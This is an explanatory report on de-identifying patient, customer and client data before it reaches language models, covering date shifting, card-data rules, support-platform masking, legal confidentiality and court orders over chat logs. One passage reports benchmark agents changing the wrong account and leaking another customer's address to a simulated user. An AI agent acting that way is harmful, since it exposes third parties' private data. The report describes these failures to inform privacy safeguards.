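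Shifting each patient's dates by a separate interval has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If a filter shifts the entry about the rash to 15 January 2032 but misses "rash seen 8/1/26" in a nurse's note, a reader can work out all of that patient's real dates. Other clues can also reveal the period. In *RMS*, a system for monitoring breathing in intensive care, old units of measurement were converted to the latest ones because the old units could have shown when a patient was admitted. In the Dutch notes, the names of holidays count as identifiers, presumably for the same reason.

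Researchers sometimes need to know the real period a record comes from, for example because treatment has changed. MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, gives only a three-year range, such as 2020 to 2022, according to *Unsupervised Phenotyping of Atrial Fibrillation Using Variational Autoencoders*. *Lifting Hospital Electronic Health Record Data Treasures* explains that some ways of matching records depend on exact times, so researchers who want to combine records from several systems should do so before shifting the dates.

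For a single prompt, counting days from a reference date may be simpler. *How to conduct an individual participant data meta-analysis* recommends this method for sharing research data. In the example, the doctor prescribes amoxicillin on day −7 and stops it on day −4, the hospital admits the patient on day 0, and the patient goes home on day 9. The model gets no false dates, and the user can add "in winter" if the season matters.

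Shifting dates does not hide a patient's age, because the birth date moves by the same interval. The patient in the example is still 91 after either shift. Safe Harbor requires hospitals to put everyone aged 90 or over in one group. MIMIC-III moves these patients' birth dates so far back that they appear to be more than 300 years old. In a prompt, "aged 90 or over" is safer, because a model might treat 300 as a typo. But this label still removes information. *Age prediction from 12-lead electrocardiograms using deep learning* left out every patient whose records continued past the age of 89, because their real ages were unavailable.

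*Quantifying the effects of pseudonymisation on epidemiological research reliability* tested how altering dates in hospital records affects six typical kinds of study. It concludes that the pseudonymisation method has to fit the analysis, so whoever prepares the data needs to know the research question first.

### A local model in a French emergency department

A hospital that doesn't want to send raw notes to an outside company can de-identify them with a model on its own machines. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* (Dorémus, Russon et al., 2025) describes an attempt to do this at Bordeaux University Hospital. The researchers wanted to use 425,680 notes that nurses wrote as patients arrived at the adult emergency department between 2013 and 2022 for a national observatory of injuries.

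The researchers compared the open models Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8×7B. Each model had to replace every name, place, date, phone number, email address and identification number with "[XXXXX]", or answer "ANONYMOUS" if a note contained none. Instructions alone gave poor results, so the researchers trained the models on 6,097 notes in which experts had marked the identifiers, then tested them on another 3,000 notes, which two experts had labelled independently.

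Mistral 7B did best, finding 96.3% of the identifiers, and 97.2% of what it removed was correct. It removed every identifier from 93.3% of the 935 test notes that contained any. Most of the other 63 notes still named a hospital, care facility or city. Three contained a doctor's name and one a patient's. The model wrongly labeled 29 of the 63 as anonymous.

At a rate of one patient's name per 3,000 notes, the full collection would contain about 140 names, but one case is too few for a reliable estimate. Dorémus and colleagues say this kind of de-identification isn't enough without other security measures, because every patient's history is unique.

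The altered notes were almost identical to the originals on a score that compares short sequences of words, but that score hardly changes when one important word disappears. The precision figure implies about 50 wrong deletions in the test notes. The study didn't check whether any of them mattered medically, whereas physicians in the Alberta study did.

Dorémus and colleagues don't report what their system costs to run. The finished model needs a graphics card with at least 16 gigabytes of memory, which fits in an ordinary personal computer, but they trained it on a much more expensive server with four specialised cards. Other hospitals would have to train their own model, because the team can't share its version in case someone extracts patients' details from it. The researchers were still planning how to extend the system to other emergency departments, and they thought processing the notes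 at one centre would be simplest.

### Staff who use other tools

Clinicians often use chatbots that their employer hasn't provided. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) reports a January 2025 survey of 1,005 British GPs. A quarter used generative AI in their clinical work, up from a fifth a year earlier. Of those who did, 71% used ChatGPT. The most common purpose was writing documentation after appointments, which is hard to do without patient details. The survey results don't show whether the GPs removed patients' names first.

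More recent figures from the United States are higher, but they cover a broader range of use. *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support* (Carter, 2026) found that 65.3% of 1,136 nurses had used generative AI for some work task in the previous year. Only 47.0% knew of a workplace policy on using AI in patient care, and 20.5% weren't sure whether there was one. The study didn't separate approved tools from unapproved ones.

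In a December 2025 survey for Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells clinical information software, 40% of US healthcare workers said they had come across an unapproved AI tool at work, and nearly 20% said they had used one. *Survey finds use of unauthorized ‘shadow AI’ tools running rampant* (Paone, 2026) reports that the sample was 518 providers and administrators and that some of the use was in direct patient care.

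Not every unapproved tool receives patient data. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed clinicians who look after inpatients at one large US hospital that had not endorsed any AI tool. Of the 54 who replied, 36 used AI in their clinical work. Twenty-eight mainly used OpenEvidence, a service that answers medical questions from published research, and only four used ChatGPT. A question about a rare drug's side effects needs no patient details, but 31 of the 36 also asked for lists of possible diagnoses, and a detailed description of symptoms can identify a patient.

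*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers from doctors who used AI in the winter of 2023 to 2024. The doctors wanted a second opinion, help with paperwork, or information they found hard to get elsewhere. Those who used unauthorised tools mostly opened ChatGPT through personal accounts on their own devices. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, half of those who had used unapproved tools wanted to work faster, according to eMarketer. About a third said their employer had no approved tool or the approved one lacked a function they needed.

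The British survey is only weak evidence about the effect of bans. The 35 GPs whose employers had prohibited generative AI were more likely to use it than those whose employers had not, but the bans may not have caused this. Employers may prohibit generative AI because their staff already use it, and GPs who use it have more reason to know the rule.

Providence, a large US health system, decided not to block chatbots. Its chief information officer, B.J. Moore, told Becker's Hospital Review (*Why Providence created its own ChatGPT*) that people would use them regardless. Moore's team built a private version that does not learn from prompts or send them to Microsoft or OpenAI. Providence can read what staff ask it, and it notifies them of this in the tool. The article gives no figures for staff use of outside chatbots before and after the launch.

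## Customer support

Customers type their own data into support chats, often before anyone asks for it, and the company can't train them to leave things out the way a hospital can train the staff who enter patient data. The assistant also has to act on what it receives. A doctor can use a summary without the patient's record number, but a refund requires finding the order, so some real values must reach the company's systems even if the model never receives them.

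### One refund chat, value by value

Suppose a customer types this into an online shop's chat window (the customer is invented, and the card number is a standard test number): "Hi, it's Priya Nair. The kettle from order 7302551846 started leaking on Tuesday, two weeks after I bought it, and I burned my hand. Can you put the £38 back on my card? It's 4111 1111 1111 1111, expires 09/28, code 482. My email is priya.nair@example.com."

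A shop handling a refund request needs to know which order it concerns, whether the person asking placed that order, and whether the fault qualifies for a refund. It doesn't need the card details, because it can refund the original payment.

| Value | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Priya Nair | Replace with [PERSON_1] | The reply should greet the customer by name, but the model doesn't need the name to decide anything |
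| 7302551846 | Replace with [ORDER_1], and give the real number only to the lookup tool | The tool can't find the order without it |
| Email address | Replace with [EMAIL_1], and give the real address only to the lookup tool | The tool checks it against the order |
| Kettle, two weeks, £38 | Keep | These facts decide the refund |
| Burned hand | Keep, and pass the chat to a member of staff | It makes this a safety complaint |
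| Card number and expiry date | Drop before storing the message | The refund doesn't need them |
| 482 | Drop before storing the message | Card industry rules forbid keeping it |

The model then requests the order lookup using the placeholders [ORDER_1] and [EMAIL_1], and a program inserts the real values just before the call. The tool's output needs filtering too, because an order record may include a home address, a phone number and past purchases that the customer never mentioned. A well-designed tool would return only the kettle's price of £38 and confirmation that the email matches and the order is still within the returns period.

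### What lookup tools need

Tau-bench, a set of simulated support tasks for testing agents, gives a fair idea of the values real tools require. *When Agents Look the Same* lists the tools in tau-bench.

In that 2026 paper, a retail agent finds a customer by email address, or by name and zip code, and then fetches the order. A telecom agent can search by phone number, customer ID or name. If a filter passes a surrogate to the search tool in place of the real value, the search finds nothing or returns the wrong customer.

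Real values, such as a name and zip code, can also match the wrong customer. No two of the 500 customers in tau-bench's retail tasks originally shared both. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person asking for help. The standard lookup returned only one record, so even Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol made changes to the wrong account. When a different lookup gave the agents access to both records, they leaked a value belonging only to the other customer, such as a full address, to the simulated user in about two in five completed tasks.

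Replacing names doesn't prevent this kind of leak, because another customer learns the secret, not the provider. It could make things worse, since a filter that gives the same name the same placeholder would label two customers who share a name [PERSON_1]. A safer lookup uses a value that only one customer has, such as an order number or the login for the current session. If several records match, the program should ask for another detail before it shows the model any of them.

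### Card numbers and security codes

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) covers organisations that store, process or transmit payment card data, including companies that do so on a shop's behalf. The card brands and the banks that handle shops' card payments decide who must prove compliance.

A shop may store a card number only for as long as necessary, and must make it unreadable, for instance by encrypting it or removing most of the digits. This applies to databases, backups and troubleshooting logs. Staff may see on screen at most the opening digits that identify the bank and the last four, unless their job requires more.

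The rules are stricter for security codes, PINs and the full contents of a card's magnetic stripe or chip. Once the card issuer has approved or declined a payment, the shop must destroy this data, even if it is encrypted or the shop holds no card numbers. Only card issuers and companies that support them have an exception. Priya Nair's purchase went through two weeks ago, so the shop has no reason to keep her security code, "482".

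The PCI Security Standards Council's *For PCI DSS, why is storage of sensitive authentication data (SAD)* explains why storing a card's security code is a problem. The card issuer uses the code as evidence that the customer has the card. If a thief steals card numbers and email addresses from one shop, and security codes and email addresses from another, the thief can use the addresses to match the card numbers to their codes. A shop that stores the code and reuses it also misleads the issuer, because the customer didn't supply it for the new payment. Regular payments, such as a gym membership, don't need the code.

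Under these rules, redaction is the right treatment for both the card number and the security code in the refund chat. If the raw message reaches a model provider that keeps logs for 30 days, the security code may stay in them that long, and the shop remains responsible for how the provider protects it. Placeholders would still require a mapping table containing the full card number, which brings the table under the standard, and the security code, which the shop can't keep.

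When a customer sends card details unasked, the shop can either secure the chat system to the full PCI standard or delete the data and take steps to stop it arriving that way again. The PCI Security Standards Council's *What should a merchant do if cardholder data is accidentally received* adds that staff shouldn't send a reply that still contains the data. A chatbot that repeats the customer's message, or emails a transcript afterwards, would make the same mistake. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Are entities allowed to request that cardholder data be provided* (2025), a shop may ask for card numbers by chat only if the channel meets the standard.

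The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* recommends keeping unprotected card data out of AI systems and using payment tokens, single-use numbers or shortened numbers instead. The principles are guidance, and from June 3 to July 20, 2026, the Council consulted on whether the standard's requirements need to change because of AI.

Common filters miss the card's security code, the value with the strictest rule. Zendesk's *Masking card numbers in messages* describes a setting that replaces all but the last four digits of a card number before the support platform stores or forwards the message. The setting looks for runs of 13 to 19 digits that pass the card networks' checksum and match a known network. In Priya Nair's message, it would hide the card number but not "expires 09/28, code 482". Gray's *Redacting sensitive data in conversations with custom rules* describes built-in rules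 for Intercom, a rival platform, that cover only card numbers and US social security numbers, so they would also miss the code. An administrator could add a rule for words like "code" or "CVV" followed by three or four digits.

Zendesk's setting also skips any number with three or more letters directly in front of it, such as "card4111111111111111". It misses numbers with one mistyped digit, and probably numbers that a customer splits across two messages.

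### Surrogates on support conversations

*Anonymous-by-Construction* (Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito, 2026) compared ways of hiding customers' details in the Action-Based Conversations Dataset. The dataset has more than 10,000 conversations between people playing customers and support staff, with over 140,000 messages and 55 kinds of request. Its labels mark eight types of invented personal data: names, usernames, email addresses, phone numbers, account IDs, order IDs, street addresses and zip codes.

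The team tested Presidio, Google's similar Data Loss Prevention service, and their own 2023 method. That method uses BERT to estimate how likely each word is in its context and removes words with a probability below 10%. A second version replaces those words with more likely ones that have similar meanings.

In the new method, a language model on the company's own machines is told to replace names, numbers and other details in each message with realistic false ones. The researchers tried it with GPT-oss 20B and DeepSeek-R1 7B.

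To measure usefulness, the team had GPT-3.5 answer questions about the original and altered versions of 50 random conversations. The questions asked for names, usernames and email addresses, whether anyone seemed dissatisfied, and whether the conversation was complete. For methods that used substitutes, the team put the real values back before comparing answers. They also trained BERT on altered conversations to predict how positive the original was, on a scale from −1 to 1.

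| Method | Marked values removed | Correct answers, all questions | Correct answers that depend on an entity | Average error after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 56% | 61% | 52% | 0.030 |
| Google's service | 65% | 52% | 36% | 0.032 |
| BERT, deletion only | 98% | 57% | 26% | 0.417 |
| BERT, with substitutes | 98% | 82% | 75% | 0.055 |
| Surrogates from GPT-oss | 99% | 95% | 96% | 0.029 |
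| Surrogates from DeepSeek-R1 | 99% | 93% | 93% | 0.038 |

The gap between deletion and surrogates is too large to be chance, even with 50 conversations, though the sample is too small to show that GPT-oss is better than DeepSeek. Some of the gap follows from the design of the test. If the question is what the customer's name is, the model can't answer it after the name is deleted, but a program can replace a surrogate with the real name from a table. On questions that depend on an entity, Presidio and Google's service did better than deletion, probably because they left many of the answers in the text.

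The study also doesn't include numbered placeholders, the most obvious alternative, which would benefit equally from restoration. The deletion method removes any unlikely word, personal or not, so its scores are a poor guide to how a filter that deletes only personal data would perform. Presidio's 56% may be low because order IDs, account IDs and usernames follow each company's own format, and a general tool needs extra rules to find them.

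The other measures are not very informative. All the methods kept the overall mood of at least 99.3% of texts, which is unsurprising because a customer's name doesn't affect it. The deletion method kept it in 99.7%, yet training on its output gave by far the largest error. These results are hard to reconcile, though a failed training run might explain the large error.

The larger problem for a live assistant is that the instruction replaces every number, including dates and codes, so the £38 refund and the order number would both become false. The scores wouldn't show this damage because none of the questions is about an amount or a date. The models also didn't have to look up orders or decide on refunds. The results apply better to analysing finished conversations, for instance to count complaints, where they are good evidence that a local model can hide personal details without spoiling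 the analysis.

Removing 99% of values still leaves about a 5% chance that at least one gets through in a chat with five marked values. The personal data was synthetic, and real customers make more typing errors. The answering model was old even when the paper appeared. All three researchers work for Veritran, a software firm. Albanese and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the extra computation, but they don't report how long a customer would wait for each message.

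### What support platforms do before the model call

Support platforms differ on whether to mask personal data for AI agents.

| Platform | Treatment before the model call | Applies to AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Placeholders, with real values restored afterwards | No |
| ServiceNow | Surrogates, fixed values or partial masking, with real values restored | Yes |
| Kore.ai | Redaction, fixed replacement or partial masking, with real values restored | Yes |
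| Zendesk | Labels that show only the type of data | Yes, for its advanced AI agents |
| Intercom | No redaction feature for its AI agent, Fin | No |

Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* says the company turned masking off for Agentforce, its agent product, because masking slowed the agents and interfered with planning and taking actions. Many customers had also reported less accurate answers. Masking still works for features that help human staff, such as suggested replies. For agents, Salesforce relies on zero-retention agreements with model providers and on controls over which records an agent can open. It also planned to offer Claude models hosted inside its secure network.

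The page gives no measurements, but the explanation is plausible, since Yuan and colleagues' agent also completed far fewer retail tasks when the real values were hidden from the planning model. Salesforce's own examples suggest that the masking was also too broad. In one, an agent has to find accounts similar to a given one, which requires details that seldom identify a person, such as the company's industry or size. Salesforce's *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking* describes a filter that hides the word "Amazon" from a model that should help a user install the Amazon app. In another example, the filter mistakes a ten-digit sales order number for a US phone number, as it might with Priya Nair's order. Masking fewer types of data would fix the first problem, and restoring the order number inside the lookup call would reduce the last.

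ServiceNow applies masking to agents as well. Snyder, a ServiceNow employee, described the system in August 2025 using an example support ticket that contained a customer's email address, phone number and card number. The model receives a false email address, a masked phone number and only the last four digits of the card, each with a code that stays the same throughout the ticket. The user then sees the original values, but showing the full card number is wrong unless that user has a business need to see it. In the example, a staff member had also copied the full number into a note, and masking the prompt does not change that copy.

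*Data Anonymization*, part of Kore.ai's documentation, covers agents too. However, the platform's conversation history and debugging logs always show the original data, so the logs need as much protection as the chats.

Zendesk replaces personal data with type labels, such as EMAIL, before sending a conversation to OpenAI, and argues that its models don't need the real values. This is consistent with Salesforce's experience, because a reply based on help articles rarely depends on an email address, whereas a refund does. However, the labels aren't numbered, so if a customer gives both an old and a new email address, the model receives two identical labels.

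Zendesk can also highlight names, addresses and other personal data in stored tickets so that staff can delete them. But Zendesk's *Automatically detecting sensitive information for redaction* says this feature doesn't work on tickets handled by AI agents. A company that uses both this feature and AI agents therefore has to check separately what the model receives and what stays in the ticket.

Intercom relies on contracts to protect personal data in conversations with Fin. According to Sher's *Intercom AI Products*, Intercom's customers cannot redact this data before an outside model processes it, but the model providers may not store it or train on it. Since March 2026, the platform has been able to overwrite card numbers and other patterns before it saves a message, according to Intercom's *Redact sensitive data in conversations with custom rules* (2026). Neither source explains whether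 Fin's model receives the original or the overwritten text. A shop can check by sending Fin a test card number and asking it to repeat the digits.

### When the customer has already typed it

When a filter blocks an employee's prompt, the data stays inside the organisation. A customer's message has usually reached the company before any filter runs, so blocking it protects the data only from the model provider and from long-term storage. Salesforce's older chat product was an exception because it could replace matching text before the message left the customer's device, according to Salesforce's *Block Sensitive Data in a Chat Session*, but Salesforce scheduled that product for retirement in February 2026.

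Blocking Priya Nair's whole message would discard the complaint, the order number and the mention of a burned hand along with the card details. Redacting only the card details lets the conversation continue, as long as the filter finds all of them. Filters often miss the security code, so a good compromise is for the program to remove the card number and everything after it in that sentence, then check whether it also removed an order number.

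A false alarm is harder for customers to get past than for employees. On Intercom, both customers and staff see asterisks in place of redacted text, and nobody can recover it. Intercom's *Redacting primary account numbers (PAN) in conversations* warns that long ID numbers can pass the checks for card numbers. The checksum accepts one random number in ten, so if a shop used 16-digit order numbers, about a tenth of its customers would see their order number replaced with asterisks each time they typed it. The shop could avoid this by using shorter order numbers, and should test a sample of real ones before turning the rule on.

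The reply to the customer matters as much as the filter. If someone asks for a refund on a broken kettle and is told "Your message contains prohibited content", they won't know what to change. A more useful reply would be "I've removed your card details, so please don't send them again. Refunds go back to the card you paid with." Zendesk also suggests a welcome message that discourages customers from sharing personal data. This is easy to add, but some people will still include personal data in their first message.

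Customers who get stuck may give up, contact the shop again or ask for a member of staff. The vendors' documentation gives no figures for how often a block or refusal leads to these outcomes, so a shop would have to measure it. The fairest test randomly assigns chats that contain card details to have the message blocked or the details removed before the chat continues. The shop then compares abandoned chats, transfers to staff and repeat contacts within a week. If 20% of chats normally end in a transfer, about 1,100 chats in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. The shop should also count how many customers send the card number again, because a confusing block could increase exposure of card details.

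## Legal work

A lawyer has to protect everything learned while working for a client, including facts that don't identify anyone, such as the weakest point in the client's case. Clinics and shops mostly need to hide who someone is. Names are a small part of the information a lawyer must protect, and the facts around them often reveal the client even when the names are removed.

### A merger memo without its names

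Suppose a lawyer types this into a chatbot (the companies are invented): "Our client, Corvane Group, will offer £310 million for Hestle Brakes, which makes about 70% of the brakes fitted to Europe's ski lifts. The German competition authority blocked Corvane's bid for another brake maker in 2024. Hestle's 81-year-old founder owns 62% of the shares and will sell only if the Sheffield factory stays open. We plan to announce on 14 January. How likely is an authority to block this deal?"

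A filter that caught every name, place and date would send: "Our client, [COMPANY_1], will offer £310 million for [COMPANY_2], which makes about 70% of the brakes fitted to Europe's ski lifts. The German competition authority blocked [COMPANY_1]'s bid for another brake maker in [DATE_1]. [COMPANY_2]'s founder, who is 81, owns 62% of the shares and will sell only if the [TOWN_1] factory stays open. We plan to announce on [DATE_2]."

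Anyone in the ski lift business could identify the target, and a stranger could find it with a web search. The authority's decision on the earlier bid would identify the buyer. The reader would then know who is buying whom, for how much, and on what condition the founder will sell. A rival bidder could use all of this, as could a dishonest investor if Hestle's shares trade on a stock exchange.

| Fact left in the memo | What it gives away | Does the question need it? |
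|---|---|---|
| 70% of ski lift brakes | The target | Yes |
| The blocked bid | The buyer | Yes |
| £310 million | The client's price | Hardly |
| The founder's age and shares | The target, to anyone who checks company records | No |
| The factory condition | The seller's terms | No |

The lawyer can delete the last three facts without losing much. The first two identify both companies, but the question is about them. Grötzner and Tippe found the same limit with technical prompts.

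The lawyer could instead ask how European authorities treat a merger in which the target has 70% of a narrow market for a safety part. This hides the deal much better, especially because it leaves out the blocked bid. The German authority blocks only a few mergers a year, so mentioning one would make the deal easier to identify. The answer will explain the law in general, and the lawyer will have to apply it to ski lifts without the model's help.

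### Confidentiality and consent

US states regulate lawyers, mostly with rules based on a model from the American Bar Association (ABA). The model's Rule 1.6 covers all information relating to the representation of a client, not just secrets. An official comment on the rule lets lawyers discuss a case as a hypothetical if there is no reasonable likelihood that the listener could identify the client or the situation. This is a useful test for an altered prompt, which the memo with placeholders fails and the general question probably passes.

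The ABA's ethics committee applied its confidentiality rule to generative AI on July 29, 2024, in Formal Opinion 512. The opinion focuses mainly on tools that learn from what users type, because they might later reveal one client's information to someone else. Before entering case information into such a tool, a lawyer has to explain the particular risk and get the client's informed consent. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. According to Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*, California, Florida, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania were among the states that had already issued guidance, much of it about the same rules.

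Corvane can consent to disclosing its own plans in the merger memo, but its consent would not settle whether the founder's terms can be disclosed. Corvane may have learned those terms under a confidentiality agreement with Hestle, and that agreement may forbid passing them to an AI provider.

The ABA's opinions are advisory, and each state decides for itself. In a November 2024 opinion, North Carolina's State Bar tells lawyers to avoid putting client-specific information into publicly available AI tools. In England, solicitors must keep clients' affairs confidential unless the law or the client allows disclosure, and the Law Society, their professional body, advises against entering any confidential data into free online tools. Under their own guidance, judges in England and Wales should treat anything typed into a public chatbot as "published to all the world". The Council of Bars and Law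 Societies of Europe, which represents lawyers across the EU, also tells lawyers in a 2025 guide to keep client information out of AI tools that lack proper safeguards.

None of this guidance lets lawyers use placeholders as a substitute for consent. Whether they need consent depends on what the recipient could learn and what the provider may do with the text, so a contract that forbids training on the text and limits its storage helps a lawyer more than a filter does.

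### Whether a chat stays privileged

Lawyers have a duty of confidentiality. Privilege is a separate protection that lets clients refuse to disclose communications with their lawyer to an opponent or a court. A client can lose privilege by sharing those communications with an outsider. In February 2026, two US courts reached opposite results in rulings on material that people had typed into public chatbots.

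Bradley Heppner, a company executive, faced charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, he used Claude to write roughly 31 documents outlining possible defences, and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents found the documents when they searched his home. In *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a federal judge in New York held that prosecutors could read them.

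Attorney-client privilege covers communications between a client and a lawyer that both keep confidential and that serve to obtain or give legal advice. Rakoff found that the documents lacked at least two of these elements:

- **Lawyer.** Claude is not one, and this alone was enough to defeat the claim.
- **Confidentiality.** Anthropic's privacy policy at the time let the company collect prompts and answers, train on them, and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.
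- **Legal advice.** Rakoff called this a closer question, because Heppner meant to discuss the results with his lawyers. But they had not told him to use Claude, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice.

The documents did not become privileged when Heppner later gave them to his lawyers. Some of what he had typed came from those lawyers, and Rakoff held that Heppner gave up the privilege over that information by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic.

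Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff read it as protecting lawyers' thinking. Heppner's lawyers had not written or requested the documents, and they conceded that the documents did not reflect their strategy at the time.

Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as a lawyer's agent, as an accountant helping a law firm can. His reasoning on confidentiality depends on consumer terms. It would be weaker under terms that bar training and restrict disclosure, though the chatbot would still not be a lawyer.

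In the other case, Warner, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan held that the work product doctrine protected the ChatGPT queries and answers of a person suing without a lawyer, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple With Privilege Implications of AI*. Both rulings can be right, because someone without a lawyer does the preparation a lawyer would otherwise do, whereas Heppner had lawyers but acted without them. Work product protection is also harder to lose than attorney-client privilege, because sharing the material usually ends the protection only if the opponent is likely to see it.

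Lawyers disagree about which approach should prevail, and neither decision binds other courts. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the result in Heppner, arguing that a chatbot is something a person talks to. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and ask whether a defendant who uses an AI translator would lose the privilege too. Under Rakoff's reasoning, the answer could depend on whether the lawyer had arranged the translation, which would be harsh on someone who opened a translation app without thinking about it. A Bloomberg Law commentary, *Client’s AI Chats Aren’t Privileged. What’s the Rule for Counsel?*, warns that a lawyer who uses AI carelessly could lose both the criminal case and a malpractice suit from the client.

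Placeholders would not have helped Heppner, because the prosecutors took the documents from his home and knew whose defence they described. Replacing names protects a client only from readers who do not already know who the client is, and the opponent in a lawsuit does know. The practical precautions are for the lawyer to decide whether the client should use a chatbot at all, put any instruction in writing, and choose an account with confidentiality terms.

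### Twenty million conversations in the copyright case

Opponents can also demand records from the provider, even if the people who wrote the prompts have nothing to do with the case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train models, and other news publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted users' conversations as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their work.

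On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations, and that the publishers were asking the court to disregard users' privacy based on speculation about what the deleted ones might contain, according to Wang's order of May 16, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025). The duty to keep new logs ended in September 2025. During those months, a lawyer who deleted a chat from a personal account could not assume it was gone.

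The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The two sides disagreed about whether OpenAI had agreed to hand over the whole sample or only the relevant conversations. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in de-identified form.

If the sample came from 20 billion conversations, each conversation had about a one in 1,000 chance of selection. A person with 500 conversations would have about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999^500) of having at least one in the sample. The logs came from consumer accounts. OpenAI told the publishers that it did not possess or control enterprise ChatGPT logs, so a firm with an enterprise account was better protected than a lawyer with a personal one.

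In its objection to the order, OpenAI (2025) explained that its de-identification process removes names, contact details and numeric identifiers. It is not designed to remove private facts that do not directly identify anyone, such as source code, trading strategies or medical details. It would leave the ski lifts and the price in the merger memo. OpenAI also wrote that all parties agreed the sample contained privileged information.

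OpenAI and the publishers disagreed about how much privacy risk would remain after de-identification. OpenAI pointed to 2006, when AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names and two Times reporters identified one of them. It added that the court had protected the Times's own chat logs, which contained the same kind of private information. In their reply, News Plaintiffs (2025), the publishers called the privacy argument a pretext. They said that de-identification had already dealt with the concern, and that a protective order would let only a small group of people bound by strict confidentiality terms see the logs. They wanted the logs by November 14. In a letter that day, OpenAI (2025) warned that producing them before de-identification was complete would "drastically exacerbate the privacy risk".

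OpenAI proposed a narrower search instead. The parties would look for conversations that shared runs of words with the publishers' articles, and would use automatic classifiers to describe the rest without anyone reading them. OpenAI inferred from the publishers' estimates that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations would match, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million. The publishers denied conceding that the rest were irrelevant. They cited OpenAI's research suggesting that 14% to 24% of ChatGPT users look for information about people, current events, products and recipes, the kind of material newspapers publish.

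ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on January 5, 2026, finding them neither clearly wrong nor contrary to law. According to the law firm Pearl Cohen, Stein reasoned that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, so their privacy interest was weaker than that of people whose calls the government had secretly recorded. He also relied on the safeguards already in place, namely the smaller sample, the de-identification and the protective order.

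The smaller sample does not protect the people whose chats are in it, and de-identification leaves the facts in those chats intact. Most of the protection therefore comes from the protective order, which limits who reads the logs. British hospitals also rely on limiting access when they let researchers read clinical notes inside a closed system.

The logs OpenAI handed over on December 15, 2025 contained more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, according to the publishers' later motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026). That is about 950 per conversation, which would be nearly two pages of text if each covered a single word. OpenAI described the redactions as "intentionally robust" and told Wang it had "augmented" the tool. Wang called the result "mind boggling" and the data "unusable".

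This is extreme over-redaction, and it probably did particular damage in this case because the publishers had to match the logs against news articles, which are full of names, places and figures. Removing these breaks up the word sequences that would show copying. OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on January 22, 2026.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a further 88 million logs, dating from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In a July motion, the publishers accused OpenAI of deleting logs after the May 2025 order and of hiding that it already had tools to search them. They also described a separate set of 78 million de-identified conversations that OpenAI held. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history"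 (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright question (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

### Research on court rulings

Courts in many countries publish rulings without the parties' names, so researchers can test tools on real legal text. The Text Anonymization Benchmark (2022), the best-known collection, contains 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. For each judgment, annotators were told which person to protect and marked every detail as a direct identifier, a quasi-identifier or harmless. The scoring is stricter than ordinary recall, because a tool gets credit for hiding a direct identifier only if it masks every mention. Contracts need this standard because one may name the buyer 60 times.

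The benchmark's original judgments are public and usually name the applicant, so a recent language model has probably seen many of them in training. If it names the person behind a masked judgment, it may be drawing on its training data rather than the masked text, so the result is weak evidence that an attacker could use the model to identify a client from an unpublished memo.

*A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (Deußer, Sparrenberg et al., 2025) describes RedactBuster, an attack on redacted legal text that uses the surrounding sentence to guess what type of information a redaction hides, such as a person or a date. It did so with high accuracy on a benchmark, but it does not recover the hidden text itself. Numbered placeholders such as [TOWN_1] already show the type, so the attack reveals nothing new about them. In a ruling with plain black bars, knowing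 which bars hide towns and which hide employers makes it quicker to search for the person.

The other attack asks language models to name the people in anonymized Swiss court decisions. The models, from 2023, mostly failed, although they often succeeded with Wikipedia articles whose subjects the researchers had masked. The researchers judged the risk low for well-anonymized rulings but expected it to grow. Their result is out of date, because current models are far stronger and can search the web, where press reports of a trial often give the same facts as the ruling, with names. RAT-Bench is newer, but it uses invented conversations, so it does not show in how many of those Swiss rulings a current model could name the people. A court or firm that relies on the old result should repeat the experiment with a current model on rulings whose parties it knows.

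The survey also covers tools built for lawyers. PSILENCE, for international arbitration documents, identifies which mentions refer to the same party so that it can replace them consistently. ANOPPI, for Finnish legal texts, does something similar and leaves a person to check the result. Consistency matters more in law than in most fields, because swapping the buyer and the seller in a contract makes it misleading. Neither tool deals with the ski lifts.

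### Black boxes over text that is still there

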